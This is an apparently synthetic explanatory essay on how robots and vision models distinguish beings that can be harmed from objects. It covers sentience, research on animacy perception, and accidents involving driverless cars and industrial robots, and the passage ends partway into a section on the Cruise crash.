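# How robots and vision models tell beings that can be harmed from objects

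## What a robot has to tell apart

A household robot has to handle people and animals differently from furniture, crockery and clothes. Suppose someone tells it to empty a laundry basket where the cat sometimes sleeps. From above, a cat curled up under a towel is a soft, motionless heap, much like the rest of the laundry. The robot has to find out whether an animal is in the basket before it tips, grips or squeezes anything.

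According to *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026), the company Figure reported in September 2026 that its humanoid robots completed 56% of trials in 30 homes they had not been in before. The tasks were tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds, and a trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole task. The completion rate measures skill but doesn't show what a robot would do if there were a baby in the bed. These robots are a form of embodied AI, meaning an AI system that senses and acts through a physical body, as driverless cars also do. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robev and colleagues, 2025) lists "lack of semantic understanding" among the ways these systems could injure someone by accident, meaning that the machine moves as intended but misidentifies what is in front of it.

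### Four properties that come apart

A test for life would also pick out houseplants, and nobody minds if a robot prunes a houseplant. People easily confuse four properties when they try to tell beings that can be harmed from objects.

Being alive is a matter of biology. Being sentient means being able to have experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure or pain. Looking animate means seeming to be alive or to act by oneself, and this impression can be wrong. A moral patient is a being whose interests count morally for its own sake. For example, breaking a cat's leg wrongs the cat itself, whereas smashing a vase may wrong its owner.

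| Case | Alive | Sentient | Looks animate | Moral patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleeping infant | Yes | Yes | Faintly; hardly moves, often under a blanket | Yes |
| Unconscious adult | Yes | Assume so; an observer may be unable to tell what they feel | Faintly | Yes |
| Cat | Yes | Yes | Strongly when awake, hardly when curled up asleep | Yes |
| Tortoise | Yes | Probably | Hardly, with head and legs drawn in | Probably |
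| Ant | Yes | Disputed | Yes | Disputed |
| Houseplant | Yes | No, on the usual view | Hardly | Not if sentience is the test |
| Doll | No | No | Yes, from its face and body shape | No |
| Robot pet | No | Very unlikely | Strongly; it moves and responds | No, on most views |
| Person on a television screen | The image is not; the person usually is | The image is not; the person usually is | Strongly | The person is, but the robot cannot reach them |

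A robot that relied on faces and movement would get much of this table wrong. The infant, the unconscious adult and the sleeping cat need protection most, yet they give a weaker impression of life than the doll and the robot pet, which feel nothing. The doll and the robot pet are lookalikes, meaning objects that resemble a living being. The person on the television may be real, but the robot needs to know whether anyone is within reach of its arms.

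The last column mostly follows sentientism, the view that a being is a moral patient if and only if it is sentient, which McClelland (2026) sets out in *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness*. The reasoning is that if nothing feels good or bad to a being, it is hard to see how anyone could make things go better or worse for it. Some philosophers think any conscious experience is enough, even a neutral one. Others think moral standing has little to do with consciousness. The review *Towards Bioethical and Functional Standards in the Slaughter Methods of Edible Insects* notes that Jain tradition extends non-violence to all living beings, which would include the houseplant. Sentience is still a sensible place for a home robot to start, since these views mostly agree that the baby and the cat count and differ over what else does.

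An adult who seems unconscious may still feel pain. In *The Edge of Sentience*, Birch (2024) describes Kate Bainbridge, who fell ill at 26 with an inflammation of the brain and spinal cord and was unresponsive for about five months. Her carers presumed that she felt nothing and never told her about her feeding tube. When she could communicate again, she reported that she had been frightened and in pain, and that she had tried to hold her breath to escape it. Birch proposes that clinicians interpret any sign of pain in such a patient as they would in a conscious one. A robot that finds someone on the floor has far less information than a hospital team, so it has even less reason to conclude that the person feels nothing.

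### Who can be wronged, and who can do wrong

Moral agents are beings whose actions can be right or wrong. Most adults are both moral agents and moral patients. A five-month-old baby is only a patient, because people can wrong a baby but nobody blames one for pulling hair.

Ordinary judgements seem to follow this line. *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007) reports an online survey in which people compared 13 characters two at a time on a five-point scale. The characters included a baby, an adult woman, a man in a persistent vegetative state, a family dog, a frog, God, and a robot called Kismet that was built to react to people's faces and voices. Each survey covered one question, about either one of 18 mental capacities (which of these two is more able to feel pain?) or one of six personal judgements (which would it be more painful for you to harm?). The analysis used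 2,399 completed surveys from 2,040 people.

The researchers then used a statistical method called factor analysis to check which capacities rose and fell together across the characters, and found two groups. The first, which they called experience, held eleven capacities, led by hunger, fear and pain, and accounted for 88% of the variation in the ratings. The second, agency, held seven, led by self-control, morality and memory, and accounted for 8%. Reluctance to harm a character correlated more strongly with its experience score (0.85) than with its agency score (0.26). Judgements that a character deserved punishment correlated at 0.82 with agency and 0.22 with experience.

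Experience is the dimension that matters for the laundry basket, because the robot has to identify who can be hurt. Engineers can easily test for agency instead, by having the robot treat a spoken reply or a purposeful movement as the sign of a person. That robot would not recognize a sleeping infant as a person.

The exact numbers deserve some caution, since each correlation rests on just 13 characters.

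The respondents were also self-selected and came mostly through psychology websites, and Gray and colleagues measured what people believe about minds, which does not establish who actually feels what. Consciousness was associated almost equally with both groups of mental capacities, so the division between them is not clean. Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017), in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, called the two-part picture premature and found three clusters, which they named body, heart and mind. The point about the robot still holds, since it depends only on the difference between feeling pain and exercising self-control.

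### The disputed edge

Hardly anyone doubts that cats and dogs are sentient, but doubt grows for animals more distantly related to mammals. The *New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness* (2024), signed by hundreds of researchers, found strong support for consciousness in mammals and birds, and a realistic possibility of it in reptiles, fish and insects, among others. An opinion piece in The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, called the declaration a "broad overstatement" that could damage research.

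There is modest evidence that tortoises have moods. In *Evidence of mood states in reptiles*, Hoehfurtner, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025) taught 15 red-footed tortoises that a bowl in one place held food and a bowl in another did not, then put bowls in between. Tortoises that hesitated over the in-between bowls also tended to be slow to approach a strange object, which the researchers interpreted as a sign of background mood. But only three of the fifteen correlations between responses to these bowls and measures of anxiety were significant.

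In ants, it is difficult to distinguish pain from nociception, the detection of harmful stimuli, which need not involve any feeling. In *Chronic pain-like responses revealed by allodynia and hyperalgesia in the ant*, Vorjans, Barrett and Czaczkes (2026) removed the end of one leg from garden ants and put them on a slowly heating plate. Four days later, the injured ants sped up at 36 °C and the uninjured ones at 38 °C. Ants with a burned leg sped up only at 40 °C, so the result is mixed, and the researchers do not claim to have proved pain. Behaviour can also mislead observers about feeling. In *The exploration of consciousness in insects*, Chittka, Skeels and colleagues (2025) consider insect experience increasingly probable, but point out that even decapitated cockroaches can show "learned helplessness", a state that looks like despair.

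The disagreement about AI systems is over whether they could be sentient at all. Computational functionalists think the right computation could produce sentience in any material, while biological naturalists think it depends on a living body. Marino, in *AI is not the kind of thing that can ever be sentient*, rules it out. Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, leave the possibility open but think current neural networks are unlikely to be conscious. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a May 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers, whose median estimate was a 1% chance that any AI system then had subjective experience. The median among 825 US adults was 5%.

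Birch asks whether a being is a "sentience candidate" rather than whether it is sentient. A being is a candidate if the evidence shows a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and is rich enough to design precautions around. He thinks it is negligent to put a candidate at risk without considering what precautions would be proportionate. His candidates include all adult vertebrates and adult insects. *Précis of The Edge of Sentience* (Birch, 2025) adds the historical argument that people in charge have often been too sure that a being felt nothing, and have overlooked grave dangers to it as a result. McClelland objects that the rule needs a threshold of probability, and that estimates for AI are too uncertain to place a system on either side of it. The objection has less force for a household robot that meets a tortoise, because steering around it takes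 almost no effort and a rough estimate is enough. Stopping a robot vacuum cleaner for every ant would disrupt the cleaning much more, and people can reasonably disagree about whether it should stop.

### Misses and false alarms

A miss occurs when a robot treats a being that can be harmed as an object, for example by mistaking a cat for a jumper and putting it in the washing machine. A false alarm occurs when it treats an object as a being that can be harmed, for example by refusing to move a fur hat. Both terms depend on what the thing actually is, so a robot that stops for a person on television has raised a false alarm, however lifelike the picture.

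With the same sensors and the same model, fewer misses generally mean more false alarms. Bumblebees face a similar trade-off. Chittka and colleagues describe an experiment in which mechanical crab spiders briefly trapped bees on some artificial flowers. Afterwards the bees avoided the dangerous flowers, but they also rejected more of the safe ones. Skipping a safe flower is much less serious for a bee than being caught by a spider, just as an unfinished wash is much less serious than a dead cat. But owners will not put up for long with a robot that stops at every cushion. The calculation for the basket is in the section "Deciding what to do when the robot is unsure".

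### From sensor to movement

A robot can recognise a cat and still hurt it. In *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety*, Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026) divide the path from request to movement into functions. Perception interprets the sensor data, and a stored state records the robot and its surroundings. A planner or a learned policy proposes the next action, which motion planning and control turn into motor commands. The sensors then register how the movement has changed the room, and the loop starts again.

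The cat can come to harm at any of these points:

- In perception, the camera picks up only the towel.
- In the stored state, the robot's cameras caught the cat climbing in ten minutes ago, but the record disappeared when the robot switched tasks.
- In planning, the record is there, but no rule forbids tipping out a basket with an animal in it.
- In control, the plan is to wait, but the arm is already moving and stops too late.

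Tsai and colleagues write that passing a safety check shows only that an action satisfied a particular representation, on particular evidence, at a particular time. They also report 30 trials of CORE, a method that works out no-go areas for a four-legged robot from its camera images. The remaining failures came from misunderstanding the scene or putting the boundary in the wrong place, not from failing to respect a correct boundary. This evidence comes from one method on one robot, but it fits the worry about the basket.

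Robots do much of this with three kinds of model. One is the object detector, which is part of perception. It draws boxes around things in an image and gives each a class and a confidence score, such as "cat, 0.31". An engineer has to choose the score below which the robot ignores a box. Raising that threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses. If a towel covers the cat completely, the detector may not draw a box at all.

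A vision-language model (VLM) takes images or video together with text and answers in text. An engineer can use one in perception, by asking whether there is an animal in the basket, or in planning, by asking for the steps of the task. A VLM is more flexible than a detector with a fixed list of classes because the question can be about anything. But other software still has to turn an answer like "there may be a cat under the towel" into a limit on what the arm may do.

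A vision-language-action model (VLA) turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements, so it covers most of the chain. Perlo and colleagues describe the method as next-token prediction, in which the model produces the next piece of a movement much as a language model produces the next piece of text. They warn that such a model can misidentify an object in view and then generate a plausible but unsafe plan based on that mistake. An engineer can check a detector's output to see whether the robot registered a cat. A VLA may go from the image of the basket to the motion of the arm without producing any such record, so a builder who wants one has to add a separate detector or train the model to output labels for what it recognises.

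## How people see something as alive, and when they are wrong

People can usually tell a cat from a cushion without having to think about it. They rely on animacy perception, the mostly visual judgement that something is alive or acts by itself. Engineers might want to copy this judgement because it is fast and usually right, but it also goes wrong in consistent ways, and some of its mistakes involve beings that a household robot has to protect.

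It is hard to say what makes something look animate. Westfall, in *Perceiving Agency*, compares a dog called George with the sofa in the same house. Movement can't be the whole difference, because a model train moves without looking animate, and George still looks animate when he lies down for a nap. Unpredictable movement doesn't explain it either, because a plastic bag blowing unpredictably in a strong wind usually doesn't look animate, and someone walking predictably down the street does. Psychologists have made progress by using very simple displays, in which they can change one feature at a time.

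### Movement

The best-known of these displays is a film of about two and a half minutes in which two triangles and a disc move around a rectangle with a side that opens like a door. Heider and Simmel (1944, *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*) made it by moving cardboard shapes slightly between exposures. They asked 34 undergraduate women to write down what happened. Only one described the film almost entirely in geometrical terms, and even she once called the large triangle "he". The other 33 described living beings, mostly people but in two cases birds, and 19 told a connected story, typically about two men fighting over a woman.

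Heider and Simmel told a second group of 36 to treat the movements as the actions of people. Of these, 35 described the large triangle as aggressive or something similar, and 33 thought the disc went into the house for safety. Heider and Simmel suggested that the triangles seemed to fight because they collided suddenly, and that the large one seemed to win because it struck more often and drove the small one backwards. A third group of 44 watched the film in reverse. All but two again described human actions, but their stories varied much more.

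The first group provides the best evidence because they weren't asked questions like "What kind of a person is the big triangle?", which imply that the triangle is a person. Even so, someone who told a story about a bully may not have seen the triangle as alive. A story may just be the easiest way to describe the film. Heider and Simmel used words like "chases" and "fight" in their own summary because a purely geometrical description would have been too hard to follow.

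In 2000, Tremoulet and Feldman reported that even a single dot on an empty screen can look alive if it changes speed and direction just once. A follow-up, *motion context and animacy*, replicated this and found a stronger impression with larger turns and greater acceleration. In the same study, observers tended not to see the turn as intentional if the dot had just reached a stationary rectangle when it turned, whether or not it left along the path that a real bounce would produce. Tremoulet and Feldman (2006), in *The influence of spatial context and the role of intentionality*, found that surroundings could strengthen or weaken the impression, and that people saw the dot as animate when they saw its movement as intentional.

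These results suggest that people look for an outside cause of a movement, and assume the object moved itself if they find none. Westfall makes a similar point about a leaf that seems alive until the observer realises that the wind is blowing it. In a doctoral thesis, Szego (2009) found no clear speed at which objects start to look alive. People who read only English also judged objects moving from left to right as faster and more alive than objects moving the other way at the same speed, so experience probably has some influence.

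With two or more objects, people can also see one as pursuing another. Gao, Newman and Scholl (2009), in *The psychophysics of chasing*, showed people identical discs moving around a screen and asked whether one was chasing another. The pursuer either headed straight for its target or strayed from the direct line by up to a set angle. People found the chase harder to detect as that angle grew, even though the pursuer was still following its target. So people may not see a stalking animal as a pursuer if it approaches indirectly.

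Animate movement also attracts attention. Westfall describes an experiment by Pratt and colleagues (2010) in which four objects moved around a screen, bouncing off the walls and each other, until one changed direction without hitting anything. People responded faster if that object then vanished, or a shape appeared inside it, than if the same happened to one of the others.

### The pattern of a walking body

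The movement of a living body, known as biological motion, is a more specific cue. Researchers usually study it with point-light displays, which show only bright dots at the main joints. *Perception of animacy and direction from local biological motion signals* (Chang and Troje, 2008) traces the term "biological motion" to Gunnar Johansson's 1973 work. Ten or twelve moving dots can give a compelling impression of a person walking, running or dancing.

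The dots outline a body, so viewers might be recognising its shape. In *The Inversion Effect in Biological Motion Perception*, Troje and Westhoff (2006) removed the outline by scattering the dots, but left each dot's motion unchanged. Observers could still tell which way the scattered walker was facing, but they did worse when the display was upside down. The useful dots were the ones on the feet. According to Scientific American, people answered accurately about an upside-down figure if its feet were the right way up, and did worse if only the feet were upside down. Troje and Westhoff suggested that the visual system contains a "life detector" tuned to the way legged animals move on the ground.

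Their experiment tested direction, not whether anything looked alive, but Chang and Troje tested both. They hid dot versions of a walking human, cat and pigeon among 125 stationary dots and asked 12 people to rate each display from 0 ("definitely not a living being") to 5 ("definitely a living being"). Another 12 people judged which way the same walkers were heading, and guessing would have been right 50% of the time.

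| Display | Mean "living being" rating (0–5) | Correct about direction |
|---|---|---|
| Intact, upright | 4.69 | 87% |
| Intact, upside down | 3.36 | 70% |
| Scattered, upright | 2.29 | 64% |
| Scattered, upside down | 1.67 | 52% |

Neither the kind of animal nor the viewing time made a significant difference, and a fifth of a second worked about as well as a full second. Turning the scattered dots upside down lowered the ratings, as expected if a life detector responds to the feet. But the upright scattered walkers scored slightly below the middle of the scale, so on average people leaned towards saying they were not alive. The motion of the feet contributes to the impression of life, but people were confident only when they could also see the shape of a body.

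The ability doesn't seem to depend on experience with screens. *Comparing Biological Motion Perception in Two Distinct Human Societies* (Pica, Jackson and colleagues, 2011) tested the Mundurucu, an Indigenous people of the Brazilian Amazon. They readily saw the walkers and had the same difficulty when the displays were upside down. They could also work out the walkers' direction from only the motion of individual dots. A more recent paper, *Adaptation of Perceived Animacy from Biological Motion*, examined how perception changes after people watch dot walkers for a long time. Its results also support the idea of a detector for living movement.

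All of these displays show something walking. Neither a person in a wheelchair nor a baby lying in a cot makes the foot movement that Troje and Westhoff identified.

### Appearance

People can recognise animals very quickly, even in still images. Westfall describes an experiment by Kirchner and Thorpe (2006), who showed people two photographs of natural scenes side by side and asked them to look as quickly as possible at the one containing an animal. Eye movements made only about 120 milliseconds after the pictures appeared went to the correct side more often than chance. In an experiment by McPeek and colleagues, people took 160 to 200 milliseconds on average to look at a diamond of a different colour from the others, even when they knew the colour in advance. Finding an animal therefore seems to be about as fast as finding a colour, but the two tasks differ too much for a precise comparison.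 The 120 milliseconds is also not an average but the earliest point at which the group as a whole beat chance, and not every individual did so.

People also notice animals and other people more readily than objects when they aren't looking for them. In a change-detection task, two versions of a picture alternate with a brief blank between them, and viewers are often slow to notice even a large difference. *Category-specific attention for animals reflects ancestral priorities, not expertise* (New, Cosmides and Tooby, 2007) found that people noticed changes to animals and other people faster and more often than changes to plants or manufactured objects. They were also better at noticing changes to animals than to vehicles, although most people have spent years watching traffic for their own safety. Westfall reports a similar result from a 2010 study by New and colleagues, and another from Calvillo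 and Jackson (2014), in which people busy with a different visual task were more likely to notice an unexpected picture of an animal than one of an object.

People can use faces to tell a living being from a good copy of one. In *The Tipping Point of Animacy*, Looser and Wheatley (2010) paired the faces of dolls and statues with similar human faces and blended each pair in small steps. People began to judge the faces alive only about two-thirds of the way towards the human end, and their judgements changed fairly abruptly around that point. The eyes were more informative than other features. People therefore seem rather strict about faces when they have time to inspect them, which makes them less likely to mistake a doll for a living being. Inspecting the face is less helpful with a sleeping infant, whose eyes are shut.

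The photographs in these experiments also showed their subjects reasonably clearly, so the results provide little evidence of how quickly people would find a cat under a towel.

### Life or agency?

Philosophers and psychologists disagree about whether people perceive life or agency (the capacity to act) when something looks animate. A houseplant is alive but doesn't do much, while a robot can appear to act without being alive.

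Westfall argues that something looks animate when it looks like an agent, and that a movement looks animate when it looks like behaviour. "Agent" here is broad enough to include George the dog when he runs to the door at the sound of the bell, whether or not he has the self-control and moral sense that Gray and colleagues grouped under agency in their survey.

Westfall first argues that people see animacy rather than infer it from what they see. As evidence, Westfall notes that people respond to animacy very quickly, and that it attracts their attention automatically and can interfere with a task even when they would do better to ignore it. A sceptic could accept this evidence but say that people see only certain patterns of shape and movement, which happen to be common in animals. Westfall replies that there would be no point in tracking such a miscellaneous set of patterns except as signs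 of something else, whereas detecting agents helps an animal find predators, prey and its own kind. This reply assumes that what a perception represents depends on what it is for, and Westfall acknowledges that some philosophers reject this assumption.

Plants are the main difficulty for the view that people perceive life, because they are alive but rarely look animate. In the part of the brain that sorts what we see into categories, plants produce activity more like that for manufactured objects than that for animals. Children also distinguish animate things from others well before they understand that plants are alive. When something looks animate, people start to wonder what it wants or is about to do, which makes sense for an agent but not for a plant.

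The other side can reply that perception makes mistakes. A life detector could ignore houseplants and still be a life detector, just as a smoke alarm that fails to go off in a fire is still a smoke alarm. Seeing the robot as alive would then be an illusion. Westfall agrees that this position is coherent and that life would be worth detecting, but finds the position unattractive for two reasons. Adults would have two separate ways of representing life, an early one that regularly gets plants wrong and a later one that gets them right. It would also be a coincidence that the living things the early system misses are those without wants or intentions.

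Supporters of the life view could instead say that people perceive animals, not life in general. Westfall considers a related proposal, that people perceive movement powered by an organism. This accounts well for insects and for single-celled creatures under a microscope, which look animate although they may not be agents. Westfall objects that a hiker can be startled by a deer standing perfectly still, so the perception can't be of movement. That is a good objection to the proposal about movement, but it doesn't affect the simpler idea that people perceive animals, whether moving or not. That idea would have to treat the animacy people see in Heider and Simmel's triangles as an illusion, but so does Westfall's view that people perceive agents, since triangles aren't agents. The evidence counts against the view that people perceive life in general, but it does little to decide whether they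 perceive agents or animals.

Part of the difficulty is that researchers have asked different questions. Chang and Troje asked whether the dots were a living being, while Tremoulet and Feldman linked animacy to intention. People can also answer "is it alive?" from what they know rather than how the thing looks. *Extraordinary entities* (Weisman, 2022) reviews studies of what people believe about robots. It found that adults broadly agree that robots are non-living machines, but readily treat them as having goals, memory and the ability to plan. Weisman concludes that the line between animate and inanimate has never been clear, and points out that plants and spirits were hard to classify long before there were robots.

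### Objects that seem alive

The most familiar false alarm is seeing a face in an object, such as an electrical socket or the front of a car. Hardly anyone believes that these objects can feel anything, so an object can look alive to someone who knows that it isn't.

That knowledge doesn't always cancel the effect. Westfall describes experiments by Gao, McCarthy and Scholl (2010) in which arrow-like chevrons drifted at random around a screen while the participant moved a cursor. When the chevrons kept pointing at the cursor, they appeared to hunt it as a pack, although their paths were still random. When they pointed at right angles to it, the impression disappeared. In one experiment, participants also had to escape from a red "wolf" that really was chasing them. The chevrons had nothing to do with this task, so participants had every reason to ignore them. Yet participants did best when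 the chevrons pointed at right angles to the cursor, worse when they pointed at the wolf, and worst when they pointed at the cursor.

Robots can also provoke a moral reaction. In *Beyond the Uncanny Valley*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) showed each of 201 people one of three videos, about 35 seconds long, of someone mistreating a robot. In one, a person broke the legs off a six-legged, spider-like robot one at a time. In another, people repeatedly knocked over a two-legged robot by kicking and pushing it. In the third, people hit, shoved and taunted a humanoid. Viewers then rated their anger and guilt, and software used their webcams to count brief facial expressions of anger.

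| Robot in the video | Reported anger (mean) | Reported guilt (mean) | Brief angry expressions (mean count) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spider-like | 3.04 | 2.70 | 0.01 |
| Two-legged | 4.19 | 3.46 | 0.42 |
| Humanoid | 4.12 | 3.15 | 0.06 |

Viewers reported more anger about the two-legged robot and the humanoid than about the spider. For guilt, the only statistically significant difference in the pairwise comparisons was between the two-legged robot and the spider, although Yang and colleagues describe the same pattern as for anger. They connect the results to the "uncanny valley", the hypothesis that something almost human is more unsettling than something clearly mechanical or fully human. The two-legged robot got the highest eeriness score, but it wasn't significantly higher than the humanoid's, and viewers didn't rate the humanoid as significantly more human than the two-legged robot.

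The videos also showed different kinds of abuse, such as breaking off a leg, shoving and taunting, so some of the anger may have come from the type of abuse rather than the robot's appearance. Participants had no chance to step in, so the experiment measured their feelings and opinions about protecting robots, not what they would do.

In written comments, one viewer of the spider video said that the robot "can't feel any pain, so it's no big deal". Another admitted to feeling "irrationally" bad for it. Viewers like the second felt protective of the robot without believing that it could suffer, and they recognised the conflict themselves. Viewers could also object to the behaviour for other reasons, such as because it damaged property or reflected badly on the person doing it. Anger at the mistreatment of a robot is therefore weak evidence that anyone has mistaken the robot for a being that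 can suffer.

Illness can remove some of the knowledge that stops people from judging by appearances alone whether something is alive. Zaitchik and Solomon (2008), in *Animist thinking in the elderly and in patients with Alzheimer's disease*, asked patients which things were alive and what being alive meant. Many patients attributed life to active but inanimate things such as the sun, much as young children do. One explanation is that people never entirely lose the early idea that active things are alive, but what they learn about biology normally overrides it. The finding has some practical importance for robots in dementia care, since a patient may sincerely believe that the robot is alive.

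### Living beings that seem like objects

Even experts keep some of that early idea. Westfall cites a study by Goldberg and Thompson-Schill (2009) in which people had to decide quickly whether things were alive. Adults tended to judge moving artefacts alive and plants not alive, and biology professors made the same kinds of mistake. The professors know that plants are alive, but they need a moment longer to apply that knowledge, and a plant's appearance doesn't help them.

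Bodies that lie still are a much more serious case than plants. The experiments on movement suggest that a sleeping animal gives an observer very few motion cues, because it doesn't change direction, pursue anything or walk. Appearance can make up for this if enough of the body is visible, which is why George still looks animate during his nap and why the motionless deer startles the hiker. But a blanket or a pile of laundry can hide the body's appearance too, leaving the observer with neither kind of cue.

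People can also recognise that someone is alive and still misjudge what that person feels, as Kate Bainbridge's carers did when they took her lack of response to mean that she felt nothing.

People who dehumanise prisoners or members of a despised group can usually see that their victims are alive, move and have plans, but they deny or ignore that the victims' suffering matters. Seeing the victims more accurately would not correct this. A robot could fail in a similar way if it correctly identified every person in a room but its rules protected only members of the household.

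### What a robot should copy

The cues people use to recognize living things are good at picking out things that act, and they are worth building into a robot for that purpose. If a toddler runs towards a moving arm, the robot has to react quickly. But it must also protect beings that are doing nothing, and each cue misses cases that matter in an ordinary home.

| Cue | Household object that could set it off | Being it could overlook |
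|---|---|---|
| A turn or a start with no outside cause | Robot vacuum cleaner | Sleeping cat |
| The movement of walking feet | Person walking on television | Baby in a cot, person in a wheelchair |
| A face with open eyes | Realistic doll | Person lying face down |
| The outline of a body | Statue, coat on a stand | Cat under a towel |

Using all four cues together would help in some of these cases, such as the person in a wheelchair, whose face and outline are both visible. It wouldn't help with the cat under the towel, which none of the cues can detect. If the robot treated the absence of all four cues as evidence that the basket held only laundry, it would be most confident when its cues were least able to detect a cat.

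People who live with a cat know that it likes the basket, notice when the basket feels heavy or warm, and lift the towel before tipping anything out. They don't rely on animacy perception to find the hidden cat either. A robot needs some equivalent of that knowledge and that habit of checking, because better recognition of movement, faces or outlines won't reveal an animal that shows none of them.

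## Accidents in which a machine failed to protect a person or an animal

The best-documented accidents involve driverless cars, because the cars record what their software does and public agencies investigate serious crashes. Factory arms and show robots have hurt people too, but most of the evidence about them comes from press reports and videos. In each case, one or more of perception, the stored state, planning and control failed, as they could with the cat in the laundry basket.

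### A robot that may have had no category for people

In November 2023 a robotic arm that lifted boxes of peppers onto pallets killed a man in his 40s at a produce distribution centre in South Gyeongsang province, South Korea. According to The Independent's *South Korea robot crushes man to death*, the man worked for a robotics company and was checking the robot's sensor before a test run that sensor problems had already delayed by two days. The arm picked him up and pushed him against a conveyor belt, crushing his face and chest.

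Nothing in the article shows that the robot had any way of telling a person from a box, so the headline's claim that it confused the man with a box of vegetables is unsupported. An arm that handles only boxes can work with a sensor that detects whether something is in the pick-up position. Such a robot would try to lift a man leaning into that position just as it would a box. The article cites no official finding and does not establish whether the sensor malfunctioned or why the arm could move while someone was within its reach.

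The answers would matter to a builder. A better person detector might have saved the man if the robot had one that failed, but if it had none, improving its recognition of boxes would not have helped him. Factories usually avoid the problem by fencing robots off and cutting the power before anyone goes in. That protection is weakest during repairs and checks, when someone has a reason to be inside the fence with the robot switched on. The Independent cites a study that counted at least 41 people killed by industrial robots in the United States between 1992 and 2017. Stationary robots accounted for 83% of the deaths, and many of the accidents happened during maintenance.

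### A label that kept changing

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself, with an operator in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates major transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the last few seconds from the car's data. Radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at 44 mph, but the software never labelled her as a pedestrian.

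| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
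| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its way |

The software predicted where an object would go from its past positions and from a "goal" that depended on its label. For example, it gave a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane, but it gave objects labelled "other" no goal. Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the past positions, so it often treated the woman as if she had just appeared and was standing still. Until the last second and a half, it therefore predicted that she would either stay where she was or travel along the next lane, although she was walking into the car's path.

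A correct label might not have been enough. The software also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, although it could predict a crossing from their movement if it kept labelling them as pedestrians. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* notes that the design made no allowance for jaywalkers. But the car didn't need to identify the woman to avoid her. Her successive positions showed something moving across the road, which was a reason to slow down whether it was a person, a bicycle or a deer.

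The software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. By then, avoiding her would have taken harder braking than Uber allowed. Uber limited the system's deceleration to 7 metres per second squared, and the rate at which deceleration could increase to 5 metres per second cubed. By a rough calculation, a car doing 44.6 mph needs about 42 metres to stop within those limits. At that speed it covers 42 metres in 2.1 seconds, so the software would have had to register the emergency about a second earlier for the car to stop before reaching her.

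The design then delayed emergency braking by another second while the system checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber told the NTSB that it had introduced this delay, called "action suppression", because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently. After the delay, the system planned only a gradual slowdown, because its design did not allow maximum braking just to make a crash less severe. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

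The NTSB found that the crash was probably caused by the operator's distraction. She was looking down at her phone until about a second before the impact, and phone records showed she was streaming a television show. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It also criticised Uber's "inadequate safety culture". The company had switched off Volvo's emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving, and had cut the crew from two operators to one.

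Uber later removed the one-second delay and changed the software so that it kept an object's past positions when the label changed. In its own simulation, Uber then ran the sensor data from the crash through a newer version, which labelled the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the impact and would have started braking more than 4 seconds before it. The newer version also included other changes, so the result doesn't show how much difference keeping the past positions made. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms without the delay, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph.

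### Hidden under the car

On the night of 27 October 2025, a driverless Waymo taxi in San Francisco ran over and killed KitKat, a cat who lived in a shop on 16th Street. In a statement quoted by the local news site Mission Local (2025), Waymo said the car had stopped to pick up passengers and the cat "darted under our vehicle as it was pulling away". Two witnesses told the site that KitKat had been sitting in front of the car for about seven seconds before he walked underneath. They said the right rear tyre ran over him as he headed for the pavement.

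Security footage supports the witnesses' main claim, that the cat was there before the car moved. The New York Times' *How Kit Kat Was Killed* (2025) describes a woman, Meg Brigman, crouching at the front of the taxi and trying to lure the cat out. He retreated towards the back, and the car pulled away. A Waymo spokeswoman said the company's footage showed the same sequence. She said the first statement had left out Brigman because Waymo didn't want to suggest she was to blame. She also confirmed that the cars have no sensors underneath.

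In another Mission Local (2025) article, Missy Cummings, who heads George Mason University's Autonomy and Robotics Center, said that these cars lack object permanence, the ability to keep track of something after it goes out of sight. She thought the car had almost certainly detected KitKat in front of it. Once he was underneath, it could not sense him or work out that he must still be there. A person who had watched the cat go under could have worked that out and checked.

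Cummings also said that autonomous vehicles "don't have a memory". Taken literally, this is too strong, since Uber's software did use an object's earlier positions as long as its label stayed the same. The weakness she describes is in how the software handles that record once the sensors lose the object. This may not be what happened with KitKat, because nobody outside Waymo has established what the car's software registered. Waymo declined to give Mission Local its video and had not answered further questions when the article appeared. Better memory would have helped only if the car had detected the cat and then dropped the record, and it may never have detected him.

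Brigman's behaviour also gave the car a clue that didn't depend on seeing the cat. A human driver who saw someone kneel down and look under the car would probably ask what was wrong. Matthew Wansley, a law professor who specialises in automotive technology, told The New York Times that the car was probably unable to interpret Brigman's crouching as a sign of a problem. According to Waymo, it drove off once she moved out of its path. It seems to have treated her only as someone to avoid hitting, although she was also the best available source of information about the cat.

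### Dragged after the first impact

A similar accident two years earlier, also in San Francisco, severely injured a pedestrian. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit the woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car ran over her, stopped, and then drove on with her trapped underneath. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines two external reports that Cruise had commissioned into a single timeline.

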